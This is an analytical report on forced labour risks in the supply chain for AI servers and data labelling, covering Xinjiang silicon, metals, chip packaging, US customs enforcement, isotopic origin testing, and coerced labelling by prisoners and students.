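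Silicon metal can also get into a server without passing through a chip. Only about 12 per cent of silicon metal went into polysilicon in 2022, according to a US government estimate quoted by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025). Much of the rest goes into aluminium alloys and silicones, which server makers use in casings, cooling parts and seals. A server could therefore contain Xinjiang silicon even if none of its chips did, though this is not a documented case.

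### Solar-grade and chip-grade polysilicon

Chip makers need polysilicon that is at least 99.999999999 per cent pure ("eleven nines"), which allows about one foreign atom in 100 billion. Solar manufacturers can use six to ten nines, which allows between ten and 100,000 times as much impurity. Some sources, including ITIF and Wacker, put the chip standard at twelve nines, but according to Bernreuter Research's *A silicon purity of 12N only exists in the world of marketers* (2025), no producer achieves that.

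Chip-grade polysilicon can cost up to 30 times as much to make as solar-grade polysilicon, and its market is much smaller. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected chip makers to use 33,500 tonnes in 2025 and solar manufacturers 1,379,400 tonnes. In 2022 the research firm Kharon found that three Xinjiang producers had agreed to sell more than 156,000 tonnes over several years to a single group that supplies solar companies from Inner Mongolia. That total is more than four times the chip industry's expected worldwide use in 2025. Customs data do not distinguish the two grades, because both have the same US tariff code.

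In its 2022 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association said that polysilicon from Xinjiang, or anywhere else in China, was not pure enough for chips, and that as far as it knew the industry used none. By August 2025 it said only that Chinese producers could not make chip-grade material "at scale".

The 2022 statement is now out of date for China as a whole. In February 2026 the Chinese producer Jiangsu Xinhua applied to list its shares in Shanghai. In its prospectus, the company says it sells polysilicon for 12-inch wafers, the size used for most advanced chips, according to GMT8 Press' *The first IPO application of the Year of the Horse has arrived* (2026). Its customers include Eswin, a wafer maker that now produces more than a million 12-inch wafers a month, according to figures in TrendForce (2026). Chinese companies' share of global capacity to make chip wafers rose from 3 per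 cent in 2020 to 28 per cent in 2025, according to *China's Underestimated Semiconductor Silicon Wafer Industry* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Silverado.

China exports some of these wafers. Silverado puts its exports at almost 1,000 tonnes in the first four months of 2026, though some of that was not for chips. Japan, the largest exporter, shipped 2,500 tonnes. Taiwan was the biggest destination for China's exports by value, and the United States was fifth. US imports of silicon wafers from China tripled from $47 million in 2020 to $141 million in 2024, when they made up about 9 per cent of all US wafer imports.

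An investigator would have to establish two more facts to connect forced labour in Xinjiang to an AI processor this way. The first is that the polysilicon has a Xinjiang input. There is no good public evidence of chip-grade production in Xinjiang. The owner of Xinjiang Daqo, a large producer there, said in 2021 that it expected to expand into chip-grade material, according to PV Tech's *Daqo New Energy completes Xinjiang Daqo's STAR Market IPO*. But Morningstar's current company profile, *Xinjiang Daqo New Energy Co Ltd*, still describes its product as material for solar panels. The input is more likely to be silicon metal. If a chip-grade plant elsewhere in China bought silicon metal from each region in proportion to that region's share of national output, more than half would come from Xinjiang, and any amount is enough to trigger the UFLPA's presumption of forced labour.

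The other fact to establish is that the wafer became an AI processor. Wafer makers outside China mainly use American, German and Japanese polysilicon, and the National Foreign Trade Council (2025), a business group, says that American designers of advanced AI chips depend on polysilicon from US and allied producers. A Chinese wafer sold in Taiwan may well become a simpler chip. But AI servers also contain many simple chips, such as those that regulate power, and their makers have more reason to buy the cheapest wafers. Within China, local wafers sell for half to two-thirds of the usual world price.

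The risk will grow if non-Chinese polysilicon producers fail. They sell solar-grade material to help cover the fixed costs of plants that also make chip-grade material. ITIF reports that Chinese companies were selling polysilicon for about $5 a kilogram, against an estimated fair price of $24. Exports from Wacker's German plants fell by 42 per cent in 2025 because its solar business shrank, according to Bernreuter Research's *US trade case to make or break Wacker's solar polysilicon unit*. Wacker denies that it plans to close its Tennessee plant.

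The US government responded by setting a minimum import price of $21 a kilogram for polysilicon and a 15 per cent duty on products made from it, both from 4 December 2026, under the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026). Solar components are the only finished products the tariffs cover, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders tariffs and price floors in polysilicon Section 232 action* (2026). The measures apply regardless of how workers were treated, but they could do more than the UFLPA to keep Xinjiang silicon out of chips if they keep the American plants in business.

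### Aluminium, lithium and gallium

Servers contain a lot of metal, and several Xinjiang metal industries have links to labour transfers. Zenz names aluminium, and ITIF cites reports about state-owned companies that process copper, nickel and zinc. Exports of goods containing critical minerals from Xinjiang rose by 21.8 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Response to the U.S. Department of State's Notice of Request for Information* (2026). This figure measures trade rather than coercion, and it cannot cover all of 2025 because it comes from a report published in June of that year.

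Of these metals, aluminium is the most likely to link a server to forced labour. Manufacturers use it in heat sinks, frames and capacitor foil, and smelters in Xinjiang produce it on a large scale. Lithium matters mainly because some data centres install lithium backup batteries alongside their servers. A case involving lithium would therefore usually affect these batteries, which the operator could buy from another supplier, and not the processors.

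The argument about gallium is weaker. Chip makers use gallium compounds in some power electronics, and China dominates production of the metal. But refiners recover gallium when they turn bauxite ore into alumina, before smelting. Forced labour at an aluminium smelter in Xinjiang would not have contributed to gallium that a refinery in another province had already extracted. An investigator would need separate evidence of forced labour at the refinery.

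### The order against Serbian copper

Copper carries power and signals through a server and often draws heat away from the processors. On 16 June 2026 CBP issued a withhold release order against copper and copper products from Serbia Zijin Copper, a mining and smelting company in eastern Serbia. The Chinese group Zijin Mining owns 63 per cent of it and the Serbian state owns the rest, according to KosovaPress' *Serbia shpëton kompaninë kineze nga sanksionet amerikane*.

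China Labor Watch's *U.S. CBP Issues Withhold Release Order Against Serbia Zijin Copper* (2026) describes how the case began with a formal complaint from a New York campaign group. U.S. Customs and Border Protection said it had reviewed workers' statements, photographs, focus group notes and screenshots of text messages. It found six of the ILO's indicators of forced labour: abuse of vulnerability, withheld wages, threats, restricted movement, confiscated identity documents and excessive overtime. The threats and confiscated documents matter most, because they are evidence that workers could not safely leave. The company says it opposes all forced labour and is checking the allegations. Serbia's labour ministry did not answer Radio Free Europe's questions about whether it had investigated.

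Zijin Mining had been on the UFLPA Entity List since January 2025, but CBP did not rely on the parent company's listing to stop the Serbian copper. It acted under Section 307, using separate evidence about the Serbian workplace. This evidence was available because migrant workers in Serbia, who came from countries including China, India, Nepal, Zambia and Indonesia, could speak to outsiders, unlike workers in Xinjiang. *Forced Labor Enforcement Just Crossed A Border* (Diaz, 2026) concludes that CBP now follows a company from country to country, but the case seems to support a narrower conclusion.

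There is no public evidence that this copper has gone into AI servers. Wire and foil makers may melt copper from several suppliers together, so a server importer could be importing the Serbian copper without knowing. The order names the Serbian company's own products, but Section 307 could also bar a server containing the copper. CBP would first have to discover it.

### Recruitment debt in chip and electronics plants

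Highly automated clean rooms turn wafers into chips, usually in about 12 weeks, but in up to 20 for advanced designs. Packaging and testing need more manual work and add only about a tenth of a chip's value. Malaysia and Taiwan are major centres for packaging and testing, and their electronics plants employ many migrants from poorer Asian countries.

The main risk there is debt bondage. A worker borrows money to pay a recruiter, and the debt makes it dangerous or impossible to quit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone borrows $3,000 at 3 per cent a month to get a factory job. If they can repay $200 a month, they will clear the debt in about 20 months. If the factory cuts overtime and they can repay only $100 a month, most of the money goes on interest and the debt lasts about six and a half years. Debt alone does not meet the ILO's definition of forced labour, but it can when lenders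 threaten the worker's family, or when an employer keeps the worker's passport or can have the worker deported for leaving.

The best-known survey dates from 2014, when Verité, a labour research group, published interviews with 501 electronics workers in Malaysia and classed 28 per cent of them as being in forced labour. Among the foreign workers, 92 per cent had paid recruitment fees. Large electronics brands have since adopted rules against such fees, so the 28 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for a Malaysian plant today. The survey also did not single out plants that package AI chips.

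In Taiwan, where TSMC makes and packages many of the most advanced AI chips, the law allows brokers to charge migrant workers a monthly service fee and restricts when the workers can change employer. Many of these workers have also paid a recruiter in their home country. The rules make coercion easier, but they are not proof that it is happening at a particular chip plant. An investigator would need to know what each worker owed, to whom, and what would have happened if the worker had left.

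### Circuit boards, components and final assembly

Capacitors have the clearest official link to Xinjiang of any server part, because the US government has listed Hunan Aihua over its suspected purchases there. We don't yet know whose servers contain its capacitors, but a server maker can check its own purchase records, which is much easier than tracing metal back to a smelter.

Further along the chain, forced labour can enter through a factory's workforce. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *ICT Industry* says that more than 80 well-known brands, including technology companies, have "potentially directly or indirectly benefited" from transferred Uyghur workers outside Xinjiang. That wording is too broad to show that any particular brand benefited. The coalition also makes a more specific allegation, that the world's largest contract electronics manufacturer, a description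 that fits Foxconn, took part directly in the transfer schemes. It does not connect this allegation to a server plant.

In September 2022 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, asked ten technology companies whether they would apply the UFLPA's standard to everything they sold worldwide. Nvidia, Dell, HP, Google, Cisco and Sony replied, while Apple, Intel, Microsoft and Samsung did not. Whether a company replied is not evidence of whether its supply chain contains forced labour.

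Transfers to factories in eastern and central China have continued, according to the coalition's 2026 submission to the State Department. That year, an ILO expert committee asked China to make sure nobody takes part in a transfer under threat of a penalty.

Chinese electronics factories have also used compulsory student labour that had no connection to Xinjiang. For *Intern Labor in China*, Chan (2017) interviewed 38 vocational students and 14 teachers at Foxconn in 2011 and 2012. The students were on average 16 and a half years old, and some were studying subjects unrelated to electronics, such as herbal medicine and car repair. They worked shifts of 10 to 12 hours, six or seven days a week. In the summer of 2010 Foxconn had 150,000 interns, about 15 per cent of its workforce.

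One student told Chan that every vocational school in the province had to send students, and that only a hospital certificate of serious illness would excuse anyone. Schools judged the accompanying teachers partly on how many students stayed, and Foxconn paid each teacher an extra 2,000 yuan a month. This is good evidence that some students did not choose the work freely. Whether it was forced labour depends on whether they also faced a penalty for refusing, and the evidence for that is less clear. Foxconn is now one of the largest makers of AI servers, so Chan's findings are a reason to ask about interns in today's server plants. They are not evidence about those plants, because the students she studied were making iPhones and iPads, and China issued new rules on internships in 2016.

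### What the presumption catches

The table matches each risk to the American rule that fits it best.

| Stage | Main concern | Link to AI servers | Best-fitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon metal | Labour transfers in Xinjiang | Weak for most AI processors; possible in alloys and silicones | UFLPA, by place |
| Chip-grade polysilicon and wafers | Chinese plants that use Xinjiang silicon metal | Possible, mainly in simpler chips | UFLPA, by place |
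| Aluminium and lithium | Labour transfers in Xinjiang | Likely uses, but no public trace | UFLPA, by place |
| Serbian copper | A private employer's treatment of migrants | Likely use, but no public trace | Withhold release order |
| Chip fabrication and packaging | Recruitment debt | Right industry, but old or general evidence | Withhold release order |
| Capacitors | A listed company's Xinjiang suppliers | Likely use, but no named server | UFLPA, by company |
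| Assembly in eastern China | Transferred Uyghur workers | General evidence about electronics | UFLPA, if the company is listed |
| Assembly in China | Compulsory internships | Old evidence about phones and tablets | Withhold release order |

The presumption works best for materials. It would not cover, for example, power supplies that transferred workers make in an unlisted factory in eastern China from materials with no link to Xinjiang. CBP could still issue a withhold release order, but it would need evidence about workers who cannot speak freely. Listing the company is more practical, because the task force can use Chinese government announcements of transfers as evidence.

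The presumption does not cover goods made by workers in recruitment debt or compulsory internships unless the goods also have a link to Xinjiang or a listed company. Extending it to all Malaysian or Taiwanese electronics would be a mistake, because investigators can reach workers there and tell one employer from another. An employer that faces a specific order can also repay the fees and win back its customers, as Top Glove did.

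ITIF wants CBP to go further on polysilicon and presume forced labour in any product containing polysilicon from China or from companies linked to China, unless the importer can document otherwise. ITIF also says that China probably makes enough polysilicon outside Xinjiang to supply foreign markets. That seems to weaken the case for the proposal, because many of the goods it stopped would contain polysilicon from plants outside Xinjiang, though those plants may use Xinjiang silicon metal. A narrower rule would fit the evidence better. CBP could presume that Chinese polysilicon is made with Xinjiang silicon metal until the importer shows which furnace the metal came from. An honest importer could do that with purchase and production records, without having to prove anything about workers whom nobody can safely interview.

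## Proving where a chip's materials came from

To win an applicability review, the importer of a server has to show that nothing in it came from Xinjiang or a listed company. This may be fairly easy for the silicon in the processor, since most of the world's chip-grade polysilicon comes from two producers that very likely buy no raw materials from China. The aluminium in a capacitor or heat sink is harder to trace because smelters and mills often melt metal from several suppliers together.

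### The paper trail

The importer starts with the bill of materials, but its part numbers identify only the design of each part. The same model of capacitor may contain foil from one mill in March and another in June, so the importer also needs batch numbers, which manufacturers give to items they make together. The server assembler's records should show which batch of capacitors went onto which circuit boards, and the capacitor maker's records should show which roll of foil went into that batch. Chip makers already track wafers this way to find the causes of defects, but they have less reason to trace the silicon back beyond the polysilicon plant.

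CBP has published a model file for solar panels, which share their early production stages with chips. According to Thompson Hine's *CBP Releases New UFLPA Guidance on Applicability Review Submissions* (2023), the file has a section for each supplier, from the panel maker back through cells, wafers, ingots, polysilicon and silicon metal to quartzite, the rock from which the silicon comes. CBP wants inventories and proof of payment at every stage, as well as the usual orders and invoices, according to the law firm Orrick's *CBP Anti-Forced Labor Guidance Leaves Solar Sector Wanting*. For a server, the importer would replace the panel and cell stages with assembly, packaging and chip fabrication.

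The documents also have to link each batch of material to the product made from it. If a polysilicon producer ships batch 417 to a wafer maker that has no record of loading it into a furnace, the importer has shown that the two companies trade with each other, but not that a given wafer came from that batch.

The last step, tracing silicon back to its quartz, is fairly new. In 2021 CBP issued a withhold release order against Hoshine, a Chinese silicon producer, which required affected importers to trace their goods only to the silicon metal. Under the UFLPA they must trace them to the quartz, according to Clean Energy Associates' *Navigating the UFLPA*, because a furnace in another province may use quartz from Xinjiang. PV Tech's *US solar facing fresh shipment delays as UFLPA enforcement raises quartzite queries* cites an analyst at the same consultancy, who said some suppliers were much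 better prepared than others to document their quartz.

CBP's check on quantities also has to allow for stocks. The amount of a material that a factory uses in a year should equal its opening stock plus its purchases, minus its closing stock. A polysilicon plant that starts the year with 200 tonnes of silicon metal, buys 5,000 tonnes from Norway and finishes with 100 tonnes should have used 5,100 tonnes. If each tonne of polysilicon takes 1.2 tonnes of metal, the plant could have made 4,250 tonnes. But if it made 6,000 tonnes, it needed 7,200 tonnes of metal, and 2,100 tonnes came from a supplier missing from the file.

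This check has to cover the whole factory. Otherwise a plant could show the same Norwegian invoice to two American customers, and the numbers in each customer's file would add up. Law360's *Best Practices for Responding to CBP's Solar Questionnaire* says that CBP asks solar companies for their sales in every country, a list of customers and a reconciliation of sales with the financial statements. These records make reusing an invoice this way harder. Even then, matching quantities show only that the plant had enough acceptable metal, not which customers received it.

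### Mixed silicon

Commingling means mixing inputs from different sources so that nobody can tell them apart afterwards. Wafer makers do this whenever they melt polysilicon from several suppliers in one furnace. If 20 kilograms of a 100-kilogram load came from Xinjiang, about 20 per cent of the silicon in every wafer comes from Xinjiang. Each wafer is then made "in part" in Xinjiang, and so is every server containing a chip cut from one.

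Xinjiang silicon can remain in a factory's crystals after the factory changes supplier. If the last batch before the switch contained 20 per cent Xinjiang silicon and a tenth of the melt stays in the furnace when workers refill it, the next batch will contain 2 per cent, the one after that 0.2 per cent, and so on. The UFLPA sets no minimum share, so the presumption in principle covers all of these batches. To keep production separate, the manufacturer has to empty the furnace before switching and stop remelting offcuts from earlier crystals.

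The same mixing happens further up the chain. Bernreuter Research considers it very likely that every polysilicon producer in China buys at least some silicon metal from Xinjiang. An importer therefore cannot clear Chinese polysilicon by showing that it was made outside Xinjiang. Battery makers have a similar problem with lithium and other minerals, because their suppliers often pool material from several mines, as Troutman Pepper Locke notes.

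A manufacturer might try to separate the material in its accounts instead. For example, a plant might mix 800 tonnes of acceptable silicon with 200 tonnes from Xinjiang and have American orders for 600 tonnes. Its accountants could assign 600 of the acceptable tonnes to the American orders and all the Xinjiang silicon to customers elsewhere. This method, known as mass balance, is common in sustainability schemes. The totals are correct, but the 600 tonnes shipped to America still contain about 120 tonnes from Xinjiang. The UFLPA applies to what is in the goods, so CBP could exclude all 600 tonnes.

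Physical separation may do no more for workers in Xinjiang than mass balance does, since the solar companies that separated their American production can still buy as much from Xinjiang as before. The better argument for separation is that officials can check it by comparing a furnace's records with the deliveries. Once the silicon is mixed, however, an American customer's tonne is physically no different from anyone else's.

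A factory may be able to keep Xinjiang inputs separate from others, but CBP warned in its 2022 guidance that goods from plants handling both were more likely to be detained, according to Clean Energy Associates. Origin is easiest to prove when a plant buys nothing from Xinjiang, because it then doesn't matter whether inputs are mixed. A solar industry scheme has begun to certify traceability for individual plants, and PV Tech's *SSI awards first traceability certification to Chinese polysilicon plant* describes its first certificate for polysilicon production. Such a certificate could support an importer's case, but CBP would still want records for the particular goods.

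### Testing cotton

Laboratory tests can check an origin claim without relying on the supplier's paperwork. The main method measures isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. A cotton plant takes its hydrogen from the water it absorbs, and the share of heavy hydrogen in that water varies with climate and evaporation. The harvested fibre still partly reflects that share.

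Meier-Augenstein, Daeid and Kemp (2012), in *Investigating the Origin of Cotton in Yarn Using Multivariate Isotope Profiles*, tested undyed yarn of known origin as follows:

1. They took five small samples from different parts of each batch.
2. They left the samples for a week above water of known composition, because cotton exchanges some hydrogen with moisture in the air, and then dried them for another week.
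3. They heated about a fifth of a milligram of each sample to 1,425°C to turn it into gas.
4. They used a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms and molecules by weight, to measure the ratio of heavy to light hydrogen and oxygen.
5. They compared each ratio with an international standard, and then compared the batches with one another.

Laboratories report the result as a delta value, in parts per thousand (‰):

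δ = (ratio in the sample ÷ ratio in the standard − 1) × 1,000.

The Turkish yarn had a hydrogen value of −25‰, meaning its ratio of heavy to light hydrogen was 2.5 per cent below the standard. The Uzbek yarn measured −39.5‰, and three Egyptian batches measured about −8‰, +12‰ and +15‰. The Egyptian batches differed from each other by up to 23 points, more than the Turkish yarn differed from the Uzbek. Meier-Augenstein and colleagues suspected that heat had evaporated more of the lighter water from irrigation channels. A laboratory with only one Egyptian batch for comparison might therefore reject genuine Egyptian cotton. It needs reference samples from many fields and several seasons, and the researchers wanted a much larger set before anyone drew forensic conclusions.

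Even with good reference samples, isotopic testing can only check a claimed origin. *How Isotopic Testing Verifies the Origin of Cotton* (2026), a guide by the testing company Eurofins, explains that a laboratory can judge whether cotton is consistent with, say, an Indian origin, but cannot identify an unknown origin. Standard results take about 15 working days, which would take up most of the 30 days an importer has to answer a detention notice.

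The published error rates come from small studies. In *Discrimination of Unprocessed Cotton on the Basis of Geographic Origin* (Meier-Augenstein, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), a statistical method put 15 of 17 American cotton samples into one group, a miss rate of 12 per cent. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be between just under 2 and about 36 per cent. Accuracy also tends to fall as the area to be identified gets smaller. *Provenancing Archaeological Wool Textiles from Medieval Northern Europe* matched 77 per cent of textiles to the right region but only 66 per cent to the right settlement. Although that study tested wool, a cotton importer faces the same difficulty in distinguishing Xinjiang from a neighbouring cotton region with a similar climate.

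A sample may also not represent the whole product. Eckmann and Beussman (2026), in *Differentiation of Cotton Fabrics Using Stable Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry*, distinguished all eight cotton products they tested. But the sewing thread in each of three shirts differed isotopically from the cloth, and in one shirt the back panel differed from the rest. They did not test the effects of dyes or of blends with other fibres. Eurofins, which sells isotope testing, says that the isotopic pattern generally survives dyeing and that its laboratory can remove synthetic fibres before testing.

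Mixing cotton from different places is a bigger problem. *Nearly 20% of cotton-containing tested products traced to Xinjiang, China*, a study by another testing company, Applied DNA Sciences, found that 66 per cent of the samples with Xinjiang cotton were blends. If Xinjiang cotton measures −40‰ and the other cotton −25‰, a blend with 20 per cent from Xinjiang will measure about −28‰. Eckmann and Beussman's repeated hydrogen measurements of a single product typically varied by two to seven points, so a three-point shift could easily go unnoticed. Measuring other elements as well would help only if the two cottons also differ in those.

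CBP has used the method on finished clothes and shoes. Of 86 tests between December 2022 and May 2023, 13 were "consistent" with Xinjiang, according to documents that Reuters obtained and BusinessLIVE (2023) published. Some of the 13 may be false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of items without Xinjiang cotton and caught every item with it, about four would be. The other nine would still be worrying, but CBP may have chosen suspicious goods to test, so the results cannot show how common Xinjiang cotton is in American shops.

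CBP does not release a shipment on a test result alone. CBP's Eric Choy said that a test on yarn "doesn't necessarily represent the actual shipment", since a supplier can have one yarn tested and weave another. The agency has been expanding isotopic testing at three of its laboratories but says it cannot test all imports, according to The Seam's *CBP Update Isotopic Testing Guidance*. A test is most useful when it contradicts the paperwork, because officials then have a specific reason to look further.

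### Testing purified silicon

Local rainfall leaves no trace in a chip. Natural silicon is 92.2 per cent silicon-28, 4.7 per cent silicon-29 and 3.1 per cent silicon-30, according to *Isotope engineering of silicon and diamond for quantum computing and sensing applications* (2014). These proportions vary slightly in nature, but refining can also change them. Lighter atoms often react or evaporate a little faster than heavier ones, so a step that uses only part of the material can leave the product with a different isotope ratio from the original rock.

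Trace impurities can identify the source of some minerals, but chip makers pay to have them removed. In the purest chip-grade polysilicon from Wacker, the impurities that most affect a chip's electrical behaviour amount to nine atoms in a trillion, according to Bernreuter Research. Any that remain may come from the refinery's equipment as well as from the quartz.

*Potential of Si isotopic composition measurement for traceability of Crystalline Si wafers* (Berail, Barre and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless found isotopic differences between finished wafers from seven suppliers. The ratio of silicon-30 to silicon-28 differed by up to 3‰ between suppliers, and the measurements were precise to about 0.15‰. But wafers that one supplier had grown under different conditions also differed, by up to 1.5‰. The researchers suspect that the production process caused this.

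The same group is more confident in *Multi-Isotopic Analysis for Robust Traceability of Crystalline Silicon Wafers* (Paviet-Salomon, Bérail and colleagues, 2025), which reports a "clear, unique" isotopic footprint for each manufacturer. The group hopes to identify wafers from companies that use forced labour. But seven suppliers are too few to show that each manufacturer's footprint is unique. If one supplier's wafers can vary by 1.5‰ and all seven suppliers fit within 3‰, other suppliers are likely to overlap. The group also measured silicon-29, but manufacturing steps usually shift both silicon isotope ratios together, so the second ratio adds little information.

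Even a reliable footprint would identify who made the wafer, but not where the silicon came from. A Malaysian factory that melted Xinjiang polysilicon might produce wafers with a Malaysian footprint. To detect the Xinjiang input, researchers would need reference samples of silicon from known furnaces and polysilicon plants, and evidence that regional differences survive every later production step. Paviet-Salomon and colleagues say the cause of these differences is still unknown. They also treat testing chips as a future use of the method. Chips would be harder to test than bare wafers because manufacturers add other materials to them and seal them in packages.

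For now, isotopic testing might expose a wafer maker that secretly bought another company's wafers, if the importer had genuine samples for comparison. It cannot show that a processor contains no Xinjiang silicon, so the importer still needs purchase and production records to show that.

### How gaps multiply

Small risks of gaps in those records quickly add up. If each of 50 inputs has a 99 per cent chance of complete records, and gaps occur independently, the chance that all 50 have complete records is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of inputs and the quality of the records.

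| Chance that one input's records are complete | 10 inputs | 50 inputs | 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

A 99 per cent chance for an entire input is optimistic, because the records for the server's capacitor have to come from five companies, from the assembler back to the mine. If each company has a 99 per cent chance of producing its records, the chance of a complete file for the capacitor is 95 per cent. For 50 inputs with equally long supply chains, the chance that every file is complete falls to 8 per cent.

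In practice, gaps in records are often linked. If five suppliers provide ten inputs each, and each supplier has either all its records or none, the chance of a complete set rises from 60 to 95 per cent, which is a good reason to buy from fewer suppliers. But a shared cause can also create many gaps at once. For example, China's decrees on supply-chain inquiries could lead several suppliers to stop answering in the same month.

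An importer does not always need the complete set of records. If CBP is concerned only about a capacitor, the records for that capacitor may be enough to get the server released. The calculation matters more to a company that wants to know in advance that no part of its server could cause a detention. The company will probably not have time to fill many gaps after a detention, because the June 2026 guidance allows only limited extensions of the 30-day deadline, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Issues Comprehensive Forced Labor Enforcement Guidance* (2026).

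### Origin and working conditions

If an importer has complete and accurate records showing that a processor's silicon metal came from Norway, its polysilicon from Germany and its wafer from Japan, and that a plant in Malaysia packaged the chip, CBP should find that the UFLPA does not apply. But some of the packaging workers could still be in debt bondage, because purchase orders, batch numbers and transport papers don't show whether workers are free to leave.

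Evidence of debt bondage might include loan agreements, contracts in the workers' own languages, records of who holds their passports, and private interviews away from the plant. None of this would help show where the silicon came from, since a factory can treat its workers well and still use silicon metal from Xinjiang.

CBP's guidance covers working conditions. It discusses whether workers have given informed and voluntary consent, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson. The model importer in the guidance checks suppliers' labour records as well as their transport and production records, as Miller & Chevalier explains. But *Human Rights Due Diligence vs Documentary Compliance*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, finds that CBP mostly focuses on traceability and that a company's wider work on labour rights matters mainly when the company asks for an exception. Under a withhold release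 order, an importer can show either that the order does not cover the goods or that no forced labour went into them, according to McAllister and colleagues.

Steptoe expects other countries to copy CBP's emphasis on documents, because border officials can review invoices and supply-chain maps more consistently than they can judge how well a company protects workers. That seems likely, and these checks could help officials find more Xinjiang silicon. But they would do little for the workers in the Malaysian packaging plant unless officials also asked for evidence of how those workers were recruited and whether they are free to leave.

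## What is known about coerced data labelling

The clearest reports of people labelling data under threat of a penalty come from Chinese vocational schools, where some students had to do the work to graduate. Finnish prisoners label data for about €1.54 an hour, but apparently by choice. Former contract workers in Kenya describe trauma and intimidation, and at least one has alleged forced labour in court. Companies also label data in Xinjiang, though no public report appears to show transferred or detained workers doing it.

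Much of the writing on data labelling is about bad jobs in general. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026), for example, describes marginalised workers around the world doing supposedly automated work in exploitative conditions. Bad conditions alone do not amount to forced labour, which depends on whether the workers agreed freely and what would have happened if they had refused or quit.

### Prisoners in Finland

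In April 2022 Finland's prison service agreed to a one-year pilot with Metroc, a company that sells data about construction projects. *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*, from the Prison and Probation Service of Finland, describes 12 workstations across four prisons. Prisoners read a document and answer questions such as whether it includes an approved building permit, and Metroc uses the answers to train its software. Some prisons had already tried similar work with another Finnish company, Vainu.

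Metroc turned to prisons because it needed people who read Finnish, and Finnish wages are high. International platforms that sell cheap labelling have no workers who know the language, according to the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence*.

The prisoners get the same allowance as for any other prison work. Min reports in *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers* that a prisoner who goes by Robin told Euronews the allowance was €3 a day at first and later €4.62. The work typically lasts three hours, so the later rate is about €1.54 an hour. A prison official called the pay fair because prisoners do not pay for food or housing.

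Robin found the work boring but had chosen it, partly for the money and partly out of curiosity about AI. This is one person's account, and the prison service passed on Euronews's questions and translated the answers. The account is still plausible. The scheme is tiny, in a country with about 3,000 people in closed prisons, and the service presents it as one of several kinds of prison work.

The ILO's exemption for prison work may not cover the scheme, because it excludes prisoners hired out to private companies, and Metroc is a private company. Even without the exemption, the work would be forced labour only if the prisoners had not freely agreed to it and faced a penalty for refusing. An investigator would therefore want to know what happens to prisoners who refuse the labelling work. Losing visits or a chance of early release would be stronger evidence of a penalty than being moved to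 the prison laundry. Consent would make no difference to the convict-labour ban in Section 307, though whether that ban can cover labelled data is a separate question.

A year into the pilot, researchers from the University of Helsinki began to observe the work, interview the supervising staff and talk to the prisoners. One of them, Tuukka Lehtiniemi, told Euronews that prisons are so strictly regulated that tech companies cannot "just start exploiting" people there. He also said the scheme cannot grow much, since its purpose is rehabilitation and Finland has few prisoners. Metroc's staff, including its founder, also do some of the labelling.

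Oğuz Alyanak of the Oxford Internet Institute, who studies working conditions, would not comment on the Finnish case but pointed out that strict regulation can also keep problems out of public view. Access for outsiders matters more here than the amount of regulation. The Helsinki researchers could go in and speak to prisoners, which nobody can do freely in a Xinjiang detention centre.

Finnish officials say other European countries have asked them for advice. The same workstations would be much more concerning in a country that punishes prisoners for refusing to work.

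### Students who had to label data to graduate

Vocational students in China have to complete an internship, and labelling companies have used this requirement to find cheap workers. Zhou and Chen (2023), in *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns*, spoke to students, school staff, labelling firms and a recruitment agency for the news site Rest of World. The accounts they collected differ a good deal in how much choice the students had:

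| Who | Work and pay | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy (a pseudonym), Shandong, 2021 | Eight hours a day for four months; just over 1,000 yuan ($137) a month | Not if she wanted to graduate |
| More than 160 students in Jiuquan, Gansu, 2022 | Labelling for Baidu; pay not reported | Reportedly not, or the school would withhold their qualifications |
| A recent graduate in southern China | 60-hour weeks for about $500 a month | She applied for the placement; some classmates went to a car repair service |
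| Xu, a communications student, 2023 | Labelling data for the AI company iFlytek | Yes; she wanted it on her CV |

The Jiuquan case is the most serious because of the number of students and the explicit threat. It rests on a message that an intern posted on the mayor's online complaints board. Baidu, the search company, had set up a labelling centre with the school and received 30 million yuan from the city government. It told Zhou and Chen that it was unaware of the situation and had urged its service providers to respect labour rights. A student complaining to the mayor may exaggerate, and nobody seems to have published the school's side. But Lucy described the same threat in another province, which makes the intern's account more believable.

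The argument against counting a withheld diploma as a "penalty" in the ILO's sense is that many qualifications require practical work. A nursing student who refuses a ward placement does not become a nurse, but nobody calls the placement forced labour, because it is part of what the student signed up for.

That defence depends on the placement being training. Lucy enrolled to learn programming and spent four months sorting audio files and tagging images of children in surveillance footage. "We didn't learn anything," she said. It also matters whether the student could have gone somewhere else. If a school sends a whole class to one company for work that teaches them nothing, and holds back a qualification that took them years to earn, the threat has little to do with education. As reported, Lucy's internship and the one in Jiuquan probably meet both parts of the definition. Xu and the graduate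 who applied for her own placement both had poor jobs, but neither described a threat.

Lucy stayed at the company for another year after her internship, as an ordinary employee. By then she was free to leave, and she did so in 2022 because of the pay. She may have done the same work at the same desk throughout, but only the first four months look like forced labour, and the finished dataset would not distinguish that work from the rest.

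Schools also have a financial interest in keeping students at work. One labelling manager said that 60 per cent of his workers were vocational students, who worked six days a week for more than six months. They earned 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month, of which their schools took 600 to 1,000. A recruiter in Jiangsu said schools took up to half. In Guizhou, a province in the south-west, the founder of the labelling firm Mengdong also runs a college. The firm employed 1,461 students in 2021, who brought in more than 19 million yuan, or about 13,000 yuan each. "Their teachers are their managers," said a teacher who worked for both. Jenny Chan, the sociologist who interviewed Foxconn's interns, told Zhou and Chen that when teachers are also managers, students have to take complaints about the work to the person who assigned it.

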